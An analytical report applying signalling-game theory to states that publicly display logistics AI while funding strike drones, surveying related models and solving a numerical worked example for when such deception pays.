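# Signalling games between states that display one military AI programme and fund another

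## Signalling games and what rivals can see of military AI

A signalling game is a model in which one party knows something a second party does not, and takes an action that the second can observe before choosing its own. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists developed the model in the 1970s and 1980s, at first to explain why workers pay for education. It also fits a problem between states as their armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI).

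Suppose a state holds an exercise in which software plans supply convoys and predicts which engines will fail. Foreign officers attend, the defence ministry publishes figures for the project, and ministers talk about efficiency. But most of the state's military AI money goes to drones that find and attack targets without an operator. A rival government sees this display but not the full accounts, and it has to decide whether to arm. If it builds air defences against a state that only wanted better logistics, it wastes the money and perhaps starts an arms race. If it holds back and the drones exist, it has no defence against them.

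### The parts of the game

The state that stages the display is the sender and its rival is the receiver. The sender's type is what it knows about itself that the receiver does not. Two types are enough here: a strike type actually funds AI for attack, while a support type funds it for logistics, maintenance or defence. The signal is the display, which can be an exercise, an exhibition, a published budget line or an official statement. After seeing it, the receiver may counter-build, which costs the receiver money and lowers the value of the sender's programme. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the same order of play for the general case: the sender learns its type and picks a signal, the receiver sees the signal but not the type and picks an action, and each side's payoff can depend on the type, signal and action.

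Before seeing anything, the receiver assigns a probability, q, to the sender being the strike type. This is the receiver's suspicion, which game theorists call a prior belief. The model assumes that the sender also knows q.

Bayes' rule fixes how far a display should move that opinion. Take q = 0.4, and suppose (the figures are only for illustration) that support types display logistics AI nine times in ten and strike types three times in ten. Of 100 such senders, 60 are support types, and 54 of those show logistics. The other 40 are strike types, and 12 of those show logistics. A receiver who sees a logistics display is therefore facing a strike type in 12 cases out of 66, or about 18%. In symbols, if x is the chance that a strike type shows logistics and y the chance that a support type does,

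P(strike | logistics display) = qx / [qx + (1 − q)y].

By the same reasoning, 28 of the 34 states that openly display strike AI are strike types, or about 82%. If strike types also show logistics AI nine times in ten, as logistics types do, then 36 of the 90 states showing it are strike types. That is 40%, the same as before the display, so the receiver has learned nothing, however impressive the display was. How much the receiver learns depends on how much more often one type makes the display than the other.

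### Equilibrium, with a breakfast

That example took the frequencies as given. In a game, the sender chooses them by anticipating the receiver's reaction, which in turn depends on how senders choose. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that fit together and in which nobody gains by changing strategy. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a graduate course at MIT, gives three conditions. Each type picks the signal that serves it best, given how the receiver responds. After a signal that some type actually sends, the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and responds as well as it can. After a signal that no type sends, the receiver must still respond as well as it can under some belief, but Bayes' rule does not determine that belief because the formula would require dividing zero by zero. Signalling games typically have a great many equilibria because this belief is left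 open, as Cho and Kreps (1987) observed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*.

A well-known example of a signalling game is the beer-quiche game. A stranger at breakfast is either strong and prefers beer, or weak and prefers quiche. Another diner sees what he orders and decides whether to fight him, which the diner wants to do only if the stranger is weak. In the usual version, the stranger has a one in ten chance of being weak. He gets one point for having the breakfast he prefers and two for avoiding a fight. The diner fights if he thinks the stranger is probably weak.

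If each type ordered the breakfast he prefers, the weak man would reveal himself, have to fight and end with one point, when ordering beer would have given him two. So the game has no separating equilibrium, in which the types send different signals and the receiver learns the truth. It does have a pooling equilibrium, in which both types send the same signal. Both order beer, so the diner still puts the chance of weakness at one in ten and doesn't fight. The weak man orders beer even though he prefers quiche, because quiche would expose him.

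In a second pooling equilibrium, both types eat quiche because the diner would take any beer drinker for a weakling and fight him. Cho and Kreps proposed a rule, the intuitive criterion, that excludes this equilibrium. A weak man who eats quiche and avoids a fight already gets his maximum of three points and cannot gain by switching to beer, so the diner should infer that anyone who unexpectedly drinks beer is strong. Wolitzky reports the objection that the rule relies on an imaginary speech in which the beer drinker explains his order, and that if players can make such speeches, the game should include them.

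If two strangers in three are weak instead, the disguise fails when everyone drinks beer, because the diner would then fight. The result is a semi-separating equilibrium, in which one type sometimes copies the other. Strong men always drink beer and half of the weak men join them, so a beer drinker is as likely to be weak as strong. The diner is therefore indifferent between fighting beer drinkers and leaving them alone, and fights half of them, along with everyone who eats quiche. A weak man then expects one point from either breakfast, so he is willing to choose between them at random.

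In the military game, the strike type corresponds to the weak man because it is the type the receiver wants to act against, and the counter-build corresponds to the fight.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A minister's speech about efficient supply chains is what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that affects payoffs only through the receiver's response. Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want similar things, but it is close to useless when they want opposite things. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) provides a clear case. A defender runs a network of real computers and honeypots (decoys set up to observe intruders) and may describe any machine as either kind. The attacker wants to hit real computers, while the defender wants him to hit decoys. The game has no separating equilibrium, and in the pooling equilibria the attacker ignores the descriptions and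 considers only the proportion of decoys. With the paper's figures, raising that proportion from 40% to 41% turns an attacker who always attacks into one who always withdraws.

A costly signal can do better, though expense alone does not make it credible. In the economist Michael Spence's model of education, an employer cannot see ability and pays each worker what it expects that worker to produce. Suppose a poor worker produces 1 and a good one produces 2, and a unit of education takes effort worth 1 from the poor worker but only ½ from the good one. Getting the education raises either worker's wage by 1, so the good worker gains ½ overall and the poor worker gains nothing. Education separates the two because it takes more effort from the poor worker, even if it teaches nothing useful. If it took the same effort from both, either both would get it or neither would. A logistics exercise might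 work in the same way, since a support type already owns the software while a strike type has to pay for software to display.

### What counts as deception

A state deceives when it chooses a display to make a rival believe it funds a different programme from the one it actually funds. The usual worry is that a state funding strike systems will display logistics, but a state that funds support systems and displays attack drones to look dangerous is also deceiving.

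*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a message as deceptive if another message available to the sender would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. With two types, beliefs are closer to the truth when the receiver assigns a higher probability to the true type. In the numerical example above, when a strike type displays logistics, the receiver assigns the truth a probability of 18%. An open display would have made it 82%, so the logistics display is deceptive. It need not involve a lie, since the convoy software may work exactly as shown.

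The receiver in that example reasons correctly, which has led some people to doubt that deception can exist in equilibrium. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives the example of a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted to the trick, the signal no longer favours either explanation, so it is unclear whether the predator is still deceiving them. Pawlick and Zhu count all pooling as deceptive, because the messages do not convey the type. Sobel's test is narrower and seems the better guide. Under that test, a strike type that hides among logistics displays deceives the receiver if an open strike display would have given it away. If the receiver would believe the same thing whatever it saw, there is no deception, even if the displays are false. There is also no deception in a separating equilibrium, because every display reveals the sender's type.

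Three other practices look similar from outside.

- Secrecy means showing nothing. Sobel's test can class silence as deceptive where candour would have helped the receiver, but there is good reason to keep the two apart: secrecy withholds evidence, whereas a deceiver has to manufacture some, and pay for it.
- Ambiguity means showing something that fits both types about equally well, such as an unarmed drone that could carry either medical supplies or a warhead. The receiver's belief stays near q.
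- Exaggeration gets the programme right and its size or quality wrong. A receiver who expects inflated claims will discount them, as employers do with letters of recommendation, and then the claims are lies that deceive nobody. States may also have reason to shrink the figure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a country afraid of sabotage would want rivals to think its AI less advanced than it is.

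Deception does not always harm the rival it misleads. A rival that would build in response whether its estimate was 18% or 82% loses nothing by being deceived, even though its beliefs are less accurate. For this reason, Sobel treats harm separately from deception. UC Irvine's 2024 announcement of a later talk by Sobel, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, describes a family of definitions that tie deception to harm for particular classes of preferences.

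### Why military AI is hard to observe

Signalling would matter little if states could observe their rivals' programmes directly, as they often could with ships and missiles. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) lists four things that determine how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use: physical features, the path of development, the pattern of deployment, and the speed of conversion between the two uses. Warships were easy to identify because they had heavy guns, armour and special propulsion, and shipyards built them differently from freighters. A metal warship could be disguised as a merchant ship, but it then fought less well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could therefore limit warships without inspection clauses, and governments relied on their own intelligence services to check compliance. American and Soviet missile silos in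 the 1970s were also easy to identify, because they were underground on isolated ranges and looked nothing like civilian launch pads.

Rivals would probably struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe predict, from their study of twenty-four weapon technologies, that military AI systems will be indistinguishable from civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose buried in the code. Hickey (2024) reaches a similar view in *The GPT Dilemma* by examining how developers build a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The same data, algorithms and chips serve civilian and military ends. Satellites may detect the power use and heat of a large training run, but not what the model is for. The finished model is stored in comparatively small files that are easy to move. Fine-tuning it for a new task takes far less data and money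 than the original training, so developers can adapt a model that plans commercial deliveries to military supply, or one that recognises objects in general to tracking a rival's missiles. Hickey's ratings, which are one analyst's judgements rather than measurements, put an observer's ability to tell the two uses apart at "very low" for algorithms, "low" for data and "low/medium" for computing power.

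Both works are about telling civilian AI from military AI. The receiver in the signalling game has a further problem, because it may know that a programme is military but not whether it is for attack or support. Hickey argues that a state has to settle the first question before it can answer the second. The second is probably at least as hard, since logistics and strike software can come from the same ministry, run on the same secure servers and learn from the same sensor data.

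Even an accurate published budget can leave q almost unchanged, because a line for computing, data or "autonomy" pays for things that both programmes need. This is an inference from those shared inputs, not a finding from a survey of how defence ministries label their spending.

Counting chips and data centres has a similar weakness, and can lead rivals to overestimate or underestimate a programme. An AI Frontiers article describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpile advanced chips and infer a surge in AI development, when the chips are for a national cloud service. The opposite error came to light after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 was built with much less infrastructure than its American counterparts, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. The article is about a race to superintelligence, AI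 that surpasses people in nearly every field, but any rival who infers a programme from its inputs can make the same mistake. Nuclear weapons were easier to detect. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb within weeks of the test, but advanced AI will probably not leave any comparable trace.

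Concealment still has limits. Hickey rates hardware as "high", the easiest part to tell apart, and a strike programme eventually needs munitions, airframes or launchers, as well as trials that satellites can photograph. Limited hardware can also reassure rivals. Washington could more easily present the American Aegis missile-defence system as a shield against Iran and no threat to Russia because it could stop little besides short- and medium-range missiles. Drones are harder to judge by their hardware. A rival can count them from orbit, but whether they deliver spare parts or choose targets may depend on software that their owner can replace without moving any aircraft.

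## Specifying the game: types, displays, budgets and payoffs

A rival that cannot judge a drone fleet by its hardware has to reason about why the owner is showing it. A game that models this reasoning must specify five things: what the sender knows and the receiver does not, what the sender can display, how much a false display reduces the sender's payoff, how the receiver can respond, and who moves when. Nobody seems to have published a model in which a state displays one military AI programme while funding another from a fixed budget. Similar models exist in work on crises, arms races, terrorism and network security, and they differ on all five points.

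### What the sender alone knows

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) treat a state's intention as its private information. The state is about to gain a lead in AI large enough to get its way against any rival and keep doing so. The rival expects the lead but does not know whether the state is aggressive and would use it to override the rival's sovereignty, or restrained and would not. This model suits cases where the state's capability is clear and the rival is worried about how the state will use it. Its drawback is that intentions can change when a new government takes office or when a state gains the power to act on them. Patell and Guest add a variant in which a restrained state may turn aggressive after it has signalled.

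*Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) models a private budget. In a General Lotto game, two sides divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. One side's budget is either high or low, and its opponent knows only the odds. This fits a case where the rival knows what the sender is buying but not how much. A low-budget sender that passes for a high-budget one is exaggerating the size of its programme rather than disguising its kind.

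*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. In one version neither state knows even its own research capability, in another each knows only its own, and in a third both capabilities are public. Comparing the versions isolates the effect of information on the race, but the states cannot show each other anything.

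For a state that shows convoy software and funds attack drones, the natural choice of type is the programme it funds. A receiver may know the sender's total budget and have a fair idea of its ambitions without knowing what the money buys. A programme also changes more slowly than an intention, since contracts, test ranges and airframes take years to redirect, even if software does not.

One objection is that a state chooses its programme, so the game should treat the programme as a hidden move rather than as given. Hendricks and McAfee (2006) faced the same question in *Feints*, where an attacker divides resources between two alternatives and privately values one more than the other. They took the preference as given, but an earlier version of their model let the attacker choose it, and they consider that version well suited to military examples. Taking the programme as given is reasonable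 if the state settled its budget long before the exhibition. However, such a game cannot show whether the prospect of a good disguise tempts states to fund strike AI.

### What it can show, and what a false display costs

The smallest useful set of displays has one for each type, strike and support. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, add silence. Their defender invests either in short-term measures such as police patrols or in lasting capital defences, then announces one of the two or says nothing. They call an announcement truthful if it matches the investment and deceptive if it contradicts it, and they call silence secrecy. This definition is easier to apply than Sobel's test, which compares the beliefs that different messages would produce, but it counts a false announcement as deceptive even when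 nobody would have believed any announcement. Leaving out silence keeps the game focused on deception. A modeller who cares about closed programmes should include silence and work out what the receiver infers from it.

Displays can also be noisy. Hendricks and McAfee's receiver sees only a signal that tends to point towards whichever alternative gets more resources. If the attacker puts a share x of his resources into alternative a, the signal points to a with probability p(x), which rises from 0 when x = 0 to 1 when x = 1. An attacker who puts everything into one alternative therefore reveals his choice, and he can create doubt only by putting some resources into the other. This is a good model of a rival watching test ranges by satellite, but noise makes the mathematics harder. For a first model, it is enough to assume that the receiver sees the display clearly and doubts only what lies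 behind it.

Costs vary more than anything else in these models. In Pawlick and Zhu's game of real and decoy computers, the description is free. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a state to make a signal costly. It can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands, so that its leaders suffer at home if they later fail to follow through. Patell and Guest, who adapt Fearon's game and a 2006 one by Robert Powell, work with four versions. If m is the size of the signal, they differ in when the sender pays it:

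- a sunk cost, in every outcome;
- a tied-hands cost, only if the sender later exploits its advantage;
- an instalment cost, whenever the rival does not start a war, whether or not the sender then exploits its advantage;
- a reducible cost, unless there is peace and the sender holds back.

In each version, a given display costs both types the same. A different approach attaches a cost to falsehood itself. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) gives the deceiver a cost that grows with the square of the gap between the truth and the report. Zhuang and colleagues let the cost of an announcement depend on the real investment behind it, and concentrate on cases where the truth costs least. If honesty cost more than deception, that alone would explain why a defender avoids it.

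It seems right to model false displays of military AI as costly, since a strike type has to pay for the logistics software it shows. With a fixed budget b, a false display that costs k leaves b − k for the real programme. Paying for a disguise therefore makes a strike type somewhat less dangerous, which a separate fee would not do.

However, display spending need not be entirely wasted. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning a war. Similarly, a support type that builds attack drones for a parade still has them afterwards. A model that treats k as lost money therefore overstates the cost of such a display and understates the threat behind it.

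### How the receiver responds, and when

Patell and Guest's receiver chooses between preventive war and waiting. The strong state in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) faces the same choice, with imperfect intelligence about whether a weaker enemy is building a bomb. War is an extreme response to a display of military AI. A rival is more likely to buy jammers, air defences or drones of its own, and Paarporn and Brown allow for this by letting the receiver buy any quantity of force at a fixed price per unit. Limiting the receiver to holding or counter-building loses that detail but keeps the calculations short.

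The payoffs have to make the receiver care which type it faces. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, shows how to arrange this. One state makes a demand over a disputed prize, and the other can accept it, or reject it and fight, with or without arming further. Arming costs k₂ and lowers a weak opponent's chance of winning from wₙ to wₐ, and a strong opponent's from sₙ to sₐ. Slantchev then assumes, with the prize worth 1, that

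wₙ − wₐ < k₂ < sₙ − sₐ.

Arming is worth its cost to the receiver against a strong opponent but not a weak one. If it were worthwhile against both or neither, the receiver would do the same thing whatever it believed, so the sender would have no reason to influence its beliefs.

Patell and Guest end the usual order of play with an extra move in which the sender decides whether to exploit its advantage, because an intention does no harm until somebody acts on it. In Paarporn and Brown's model, the sender commits to a public rule for how often each budget will produce each signal before it learns its own budget. That might describe a ministry bound by a strict disclosure law, but not one that can check its budget before deciding what to display.

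Zhuang and colleagues repeat the exchange over several periods, so the attacker can learn. In one version, the attacker sees each investment one period late, so a deception can last only one period. A single round is a fair simplification if the receiver must decide soon after the display whether to start a counter-programme, and cannot easily reverse that decision.

### Three aims of deception

A strike type may display logistics so that its rival holds back. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, calls this kind of signalling reassurance, in which a state tries to convince another that their goals are compatible. States with incompatible goals then have reason to imitate states with compatible ones. Yoder gives three conditions. The receiver must be unsure of the sender's goals, and the conflict must not be so deep that the sender would rather press its claims immediately.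 The receiver must also be able to protect itself in a way that harms the sender, because otherwise the sender has nothing to gain by reassuring it.

Coercive bargaining creates the opposite incentive, to feign strength. Both sides know they disagree, over territory for instance, and the sender wants to seem readier to fight so that it gets more. A state that funds maintenance software might therefore parade attack drones. Yoder writes about goals and resolve, not weapons programmes, so this is an analogy, though a close one.

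A state can have reasons to show its strength and to hide it at the same time. In the autumn of 1950, China had reason to show its strength, because it wanted to deter American forces from advancing through North Korea, but it also wanted surprise if deterrence failed. It secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. Even in late November, the American command estimated that there were about 70,000. Slantchev's model explains this choice by showing that a strong state that hides its strength accepts a worse bargaining position in order to fight more effectively if war comes.

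A sender may also expect its rival to spend regardless, and want to misdirect that spending. Hendricks and McAfee's main example is Operation Fortitude, in which the Allies placed plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover to suggest a landing at Calais. Nineteen German divisions were still near Calais after the Normandy landings. They also say that drug companies patent dead-end products to misdirect competitors' research. A state might likewise parade drone swarms so that its rival buys jammers, while spending its own money on software for cyberattacks.

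These aims need different payoffs because under each one the types want the receiver to believe different things. When the aim is to hide a threat, both strike and support types want the receiver to believe the programme is for support. When the aim is to look strong, both want the receiver to believe it is for strike. With a feint, each type wants to pass for the other. The Allies wanted the Germans to expect Calais because they were going to Normandy, and would have wanted them to expect Normandy if they had been going to Calais. A modeller therefore cannot use payoffs built for one aim to draw conclusions about another.

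| Model | What the sender alone knows | Signal and its cost | Receiver's choice | Aim of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patell and Guest | Whether it is restrained or aggressive | Signal of size m, payable in different outcomes | Preventive war or not | Hiding a threat |
| Paarporn and Brown | High or low budget | "High" or "low", free, under a rule fixed in advance | How much force to buy | Feigning strength |
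| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Its own capability, in one of three versions | None | Both states choose safety levels at once | None |
| Hendricks and McAfee | Which alternative it values more | Noisy sign of its spending; a feint uses up resources | How to divide its own resources | Misdirecting the rival |
| Slantchev, *Feigning Weakness* | Whether it is weak or strong | A demand; a modest one gains less if accepted | Accept, fight, or arm and fight | Hiding strength |
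| Zhuang and colleagues | An attribute such as its costs or the value of its targets | Announcement or silence; cost depends on the real investment | Attack or not, in each period | Looking like a less attractive target |
| Pawlick and Zhu | Whether a computer is real or a decoy | Free description | Attack or withdraw | Misdirecting the rival |
| Worked example | Strike or support programme | Strike or support display; a false one takes money from the programme | Hold or counter-build | Hiding a threat |

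These papers use the same letters for different things. In this report, q is the receiver's suspicion, but Paarporn and Brown use it for the chance that a poor sender signals "high", and Hendricks and McAfee use it for the sender's type.

### The worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from real programmes. The sender has a budget of b = 10. A display that matches the real programme is free, and a false one costs k = 2, whether a strike type displays support or the reverse. Each unit spent on the real programme is worth 1 to the sender if the receiver holds and 0.4 if the receiver counter-builds. Counter-building costs the receiver 3. The receiver also loses an amount equal to the value a strike programme still has for the sender, but loses nothing to a support programme.

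A strike type that displays support has 10 − 2 = 8 units left for its drones. If the receiver holds, the sender gets 8 and the receiver loses 8. If the receiver counter-builds, the sender gets 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, and the receiver loses that 3.2 plus the 3 it spent on counter-building, for a total of 6.2. The other cases work the same way. The last two columns list the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

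| Type | Display | Units in the real programme | Receiver holds | Receiver counter-builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Strike | 10 | 10, −10 | 4, −7 |
| Strike | Support | 8 | 8, −8 | 3.2, −6.2 |
| Support | Support | 10 | 10, 0 | 4, −3 |
| Support | Strike | 8 | 8, 0 | 3.2, −3 |

These values meet the same requirement as Slantchev's inequality. By giving up 3 units to counter-build, the receiver removes 6 units of harm from an openly displayed strike programme and 4.8 from a disguised one, but none from a support programme. If it knew the type, it would counter-build against a strike programme and hold against a support programme. Because it doesn't, its choice depends partly on q, which the example does not specify.

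Some of the simplifications are crude. Air defences would probably hurt a logistics programme much less than a drone fleet, yet both lose 60% of their value here. Some loss is necessary, because a support type that lost nothing would not care what its rival believed. The example also assumes that a strike programme harms the receiver exactly as much as it benefits the sender, so it cannot represent a state that builds attack drones mainly to deter. It also covers only attempts to hide a threat. To study feigned strength, a modeller would have to give the receiver the option of conceding something, and to study feints, two kinds of counter-build that each work against a different programme.

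The payoffs do not reward the sender for misleading its rival in itself. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) uses the term *purposeful deception* for deception that arises because it improves the deceiver's result. In one of its examples, a defender sends resources to a decoy with probability 0.29, which seems wasteful, but the doubt this creates in the attacker improves the defender's overall performance. If the modeller instead adds a bonus for the rival's false beliefs, the sender may deceive even when doing so leaves it worse off in every other respect.

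### Common errors

A modeller can easily make displays free by accident, by drawing up payoffs with only a row for each type and a column for each response. This leaves the display out of the payoffs, so the game is cheap talk even if the text describes an expensive exercise. In the worked example, this is the same as setting k = 0, which makes the two strike rows identical and the two support rows identical. Subtracting 2 from both types' payoffs for either display hardly helps, because it lowers their payoffs without making one display more attractive than the other.

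Another mistake is to leave out the honest type because the deceiver seems more interesting. If every possible sender is a strike type, then q = 1 and the receiver counter-builds whatever it sees. With no honest sender to imitate, a strike type that displays support gets 3.2 instead of 4, so it never gains from deception. The support type also needs its own payoffs and choices, because it may want to change its displays if strike types begin to copy them.

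Assuming that the receiver believes what it sees is perhaps the most tempting error. If the receiver held after every support display, every strike type would display support and get 8. But a receiver that knew this would learn nothing from the display. Suppose nine senders in ten are strike types. The receiver would lose 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average by holding and 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.88 by counter-building, so it would counter-build and the disguise would fail. If the receiver thinks strike types are less common, the disguise may succeed, but that has to be worked out by solving the game.

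Assuming total disbelief is no safer. Hendricks and McAfee point out that if the receiver ignored the signal, the attacker would stop spending on feints and put more into his real target, and the signal would then be worth heeding. A modeller can still include gullible receivers if the game specifies them explicitly. Vincent Crawford did this in a 2003 model with free messages and directly opposed interests. Because some players in it are naive, a sophisticated sender can sometimes fool even a sophisticated receiver.

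## Solving the game: when deception pays and for whom

To solve the worked example, a modeller tries each pattern of displays, works out what the receiver would infer from it, and checks whether either type would then prefer a different display. Two types and two displays allow only a few patterns.

### Why honest displays fail

Suppose each type displays what it funds. The receiver can then tell the types apart, so it counter-builds after strike displays and holds after support displays. A strike type that displays honestly gets 4. If it switched to a support display, it would get 8, because the receiver would believe the display and the 8 units left for its drones would keep their full value. The strike type therefore switches, so honesty is not an equilibrium. The support type has no reason to change because it already gets 10, the most any sender can get in this game.

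A false display leaves 10 − k units for the real programme, so a strike type stays honest only if 10 − k is no more than 4, which requires k to be at least 6. In other words, the strike type must lose at least as much from the disguise as it would from the counter-build. No strike type then uses the disguise, and support types still display their own software without giving up any units. Sobel notes that a sender never does better in a separating equilibrium than it would if the receiver knew its type. In models like Spence's, unlike for the support types here, every type but the lowest does worse, because it has to spend resources on the signal.

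When k is between 5 and 6, a disguised strike type has fewer than 5 units left, and a counter-build that costs 3 units would remove less than 3 units of harm. The receiver would therefore hold whatever it believed about the sender's type. The strike type still prefers the disguise, since it keeps more than 4 units, but the receiver now holds because the strike type has partly disarmed.

The types could also swap displays, with strike types showing support and support types showing strike. A rational receiver would recognise the swap and counter-build against support displays, leaving the strike type with 3.2. The strike type would get 10 by displaying strike instead, because the receiver would take it for a support type. So this pattern fails too, and the worked example has no separating equilibrium.

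### Hiding among honest senders

Now let both types display support. The display tells the receiver nothing, so it still puts the chance of a strike type at q. If it holds, it loses 8 to a strike type and nothing to a support type, or 8q on average. If it counter-builds, it loses 6.2q + 3(1 − q), which is 3 + 3.2q. Holding is better as long as

8q ≤ 3 + 3.2q, or q ≤ 3/(0.6 × 8) = 0.625.

The fraction compares what a counter-build costs, 3, with what it saves against a disguised strike programme, which is 60% of 8.

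At q = 0.4 the receiver therefore holds. The strike type gets 8, twice what it would get by displaying its programme openly, and the support type gets its full 10. The receiver loses 3.2 on average, against 2.8 if every sender told the truth. It knows that four in ten support displays come from strike types, but it holds because it would lose 4.28 by counter-building against all of them.

The strike type gains 4 from its disguise, but the receiver loses only 1 more to a disguised strike type than to an open one (8 instead of 7). These amounts differ by 3 because the disguise prevents a counter-build. When the receiver holds, it loses exactly what the strike programme is worth to its owner, so the two payoffs sum to zero. When it counter-builds, the two sides together are 3 worse off. If attack drones did more damage than they were worth to their owner, the receiver would lose more from deception.

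### When suspicion is high

At q = 0.8 the same disguise fails. If every sender displayed support, the receiver would counter-build, and a disguised strike type would get 3.2, less than the 4 it would get by displaying its strike programme openly. But if every strike type displayed openly, the receiver would trust support displays again, and a disguise would be worth 8. The only equilibrium is therefore semi-separating, in which support types always display support and some strike types copy them.

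Suppose 48 of 60 senders are strike types and 12 are support types. The receiver is undecided about support displays only if 62.5% of them come from strike types. This happens when 20 strike types display support programmes alongside the 12 support types, since 20 is 62.5% of 32. The other 28 strike types show what they fund. A strike type therefore deceives with probability 20/48, or about 42%. If the share of strike types, q, is above 0.625, this probability is 5(1 − q)/(3q).

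The receiver has to make strike types indifferent between disguise and openness. If it counter-builds against a share c of support displays, a disguised strike type expects a payoff of 8(1 − c) + 3.2c. This equals the payoff of 4 from openness when c = 5/6, or about 83%.

Strike types then earn 4 whichever display they choose, so deception gains them nothing. Honest support types suffer because the receiver counter-builds against five in six of them, which cuts their average payoff from 10 to 5. The receiver loses about 5.9, slightly more than the 5.6 it would lose if it knew every sender's type.

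These probabilities can arise even if no defence ministry chooses at random. If states differ slightly in how much they must give up to disguise a programme, those that give up less will disguise theirs and the rest won't, and the 42% is the share that do. The receiver may also have definite reasons for its choice that the sender cannot see.

As suspicion rises further, deception becomes rarer. About 71% of strike types deceive at q = 0.7, and 19% at q = 0.9. This does not help honest senders, because the receiver's 83% depends only on the strike type's payoffs. A support type therefore has an expected payoff of 5 at every level of suspicion between 0.625 and 1.

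The sender's payoffs halve as q rises past 0.625, from 8 to 4 for a strike type and from 10 to 5 for a support type. The receiver's average loss does not jump, because the receiver is indifferent between holding and counter-building at the threshold. The same happens to the defender (the sender) and the attacker (the receiver) in Pawlick and Zhu's game of real and decoy computers. The model assumes that the sender knows q exactly, but a real state has to guess how suspicious its rival is. If q is near the threshold, a small error could halve the value of the state's programme.

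### What would an unexpected display mean?

When both types display support, nobody makes a strike display, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the receiver should believe if it saw one. The equilibrium depends on that belief. If the receiver would hold after a strike display, a strike type would make one and get 10. It displays support only if it expects the receiver to counter-build after a strike display with a probability of at least one third. The receiver is willing to counter-build if it believes the probability of a strike type is at least 0.5.

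That belief seems natural, but the opposite convention can also be an equilibrium. Suppose q = 0.4 and both types display strike AI. The receiver holds, since 0.4 is below the 0.5 at which it would counter-build against an undisguised programme. Strike types get 10. Support types get only 8 because they pay for attack drones to display, but they do so because the receiver would take a support display for a disguise and counter-build. The receiver loses 4 on average. By Sobel's test, the support types are not deceiving the receiver, because their false display leaves it giving the truth a 60% chance, whereas an honest display would leave it giving the truth 37.5% or less.

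The intuitive criterion separates the two conventions, because it has the receiver rule out any type that could not gain from the unexpected display.

- When both types display support, the unexpected display is strike. A support type could get at most 8 from it and already has 10, so the receiver should rule it out. A strike type has 8 and could hope for 10. The receiver should conclude that it faces a strike type and counter-build, which leaves the strike type with 4. Nobody gains by switching, and the equilibrium survives.
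- When both types display strike, the unexpected display is support. A strike type could get at most 8 from it and already has 10, so the receiver should conclude that it faces a support type and hold. The support type would then get 10 instead of 8, so it switches, and the equilibrium collapses.

Pooling on strike is an equilibrium only up to q = 0.5. Above that, the receiver would counter-build against the shared strike display, and support types would do better to save the cost of the display. The intuitive criterion therefore leaves one outcome at nearly every level of suspicion: pooling on support below q = 0.625 and the semi-separating equilibrium above it.

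The criterion usually rules out pooling. Cho and Kreps showed that it removes every pooling equilibrium from Spence's model with two types of worker. A good worker in a pool earns the average wage, so he has reason to get a little more education and stand out. In the worked example, a support type has no such reason when q is below 0.625, because it already gets its highest possible payoff. At q = 0.8 it gets only 5, and it would gladly take on a burdensome display if copying that display would leave strike types worse off, but the example does not include one.

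Learning models reach similar conclusions without the imaginary speech behind the intuitive criterion. Wolitzky describes research that models a large population of senders and receivers who learn by trial and error. Some senders try each signal, so even unexpected signals get their meaning from experience. The resulting rule is stricter than the intuitive criterion in every signalling game, so it also rules out pooling on strike.

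Another approach is to charge the receiver for looking. Suppose the diner in the breakfast game must pay a small fee to see what the stranger orders. If everyone eats quiche, he has no reason to pay, so his threat to fight beer drinkers is not credible and this equilibrium disappears. The equilibrium in which everyone drinks beer changes too, because the order would tell the diner nothing, he would stop looking, and weak men would go back to quiche. Just enough weak men must therefore eat quiche to make looking worthwhile, and their number shrinks towards zero as the fee does.

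The same argument applies to military displays at q = 0.4. The rival keeps sending analysts to a state's exercises because a few strike programmes are open. If it learned nothing from the exercises, it would eventually stop sending analysts, and strike types could then stop paying for the disguise.

### Better off than what?

Whether deception raises the deceiver's payoff depends on what we compare the equilibrium with. Three alternatives are useful: the receiver knows the sender's type, neither type displays anything, or the receiver believes every display. If neither type displays anything, each programme keeps its full 10 units, and the receiver holds only if 10q ≤ 3 + 4q, or q ≤ 0.5.

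Each cell gives the strike type's payoff, the support type's payoff and the receiver's average loss.

| | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver knows the type | 4, 10, 2.8 | 4, 10, 4.2 | 4, 10, 5.6 |
| No displays | 10, 10, 4.0 | 4, 4, 5.4 | 4, 4, 6.2 |
| Credulous receiver | 8, 10, 3.2 | 8, 10, 4.8 | 8, 10, 6.4 |
| Equilibrium with a rational receiver | 8, 10, 3.2 | 8, 10, 4.8 | 4, 5, 5.9 |

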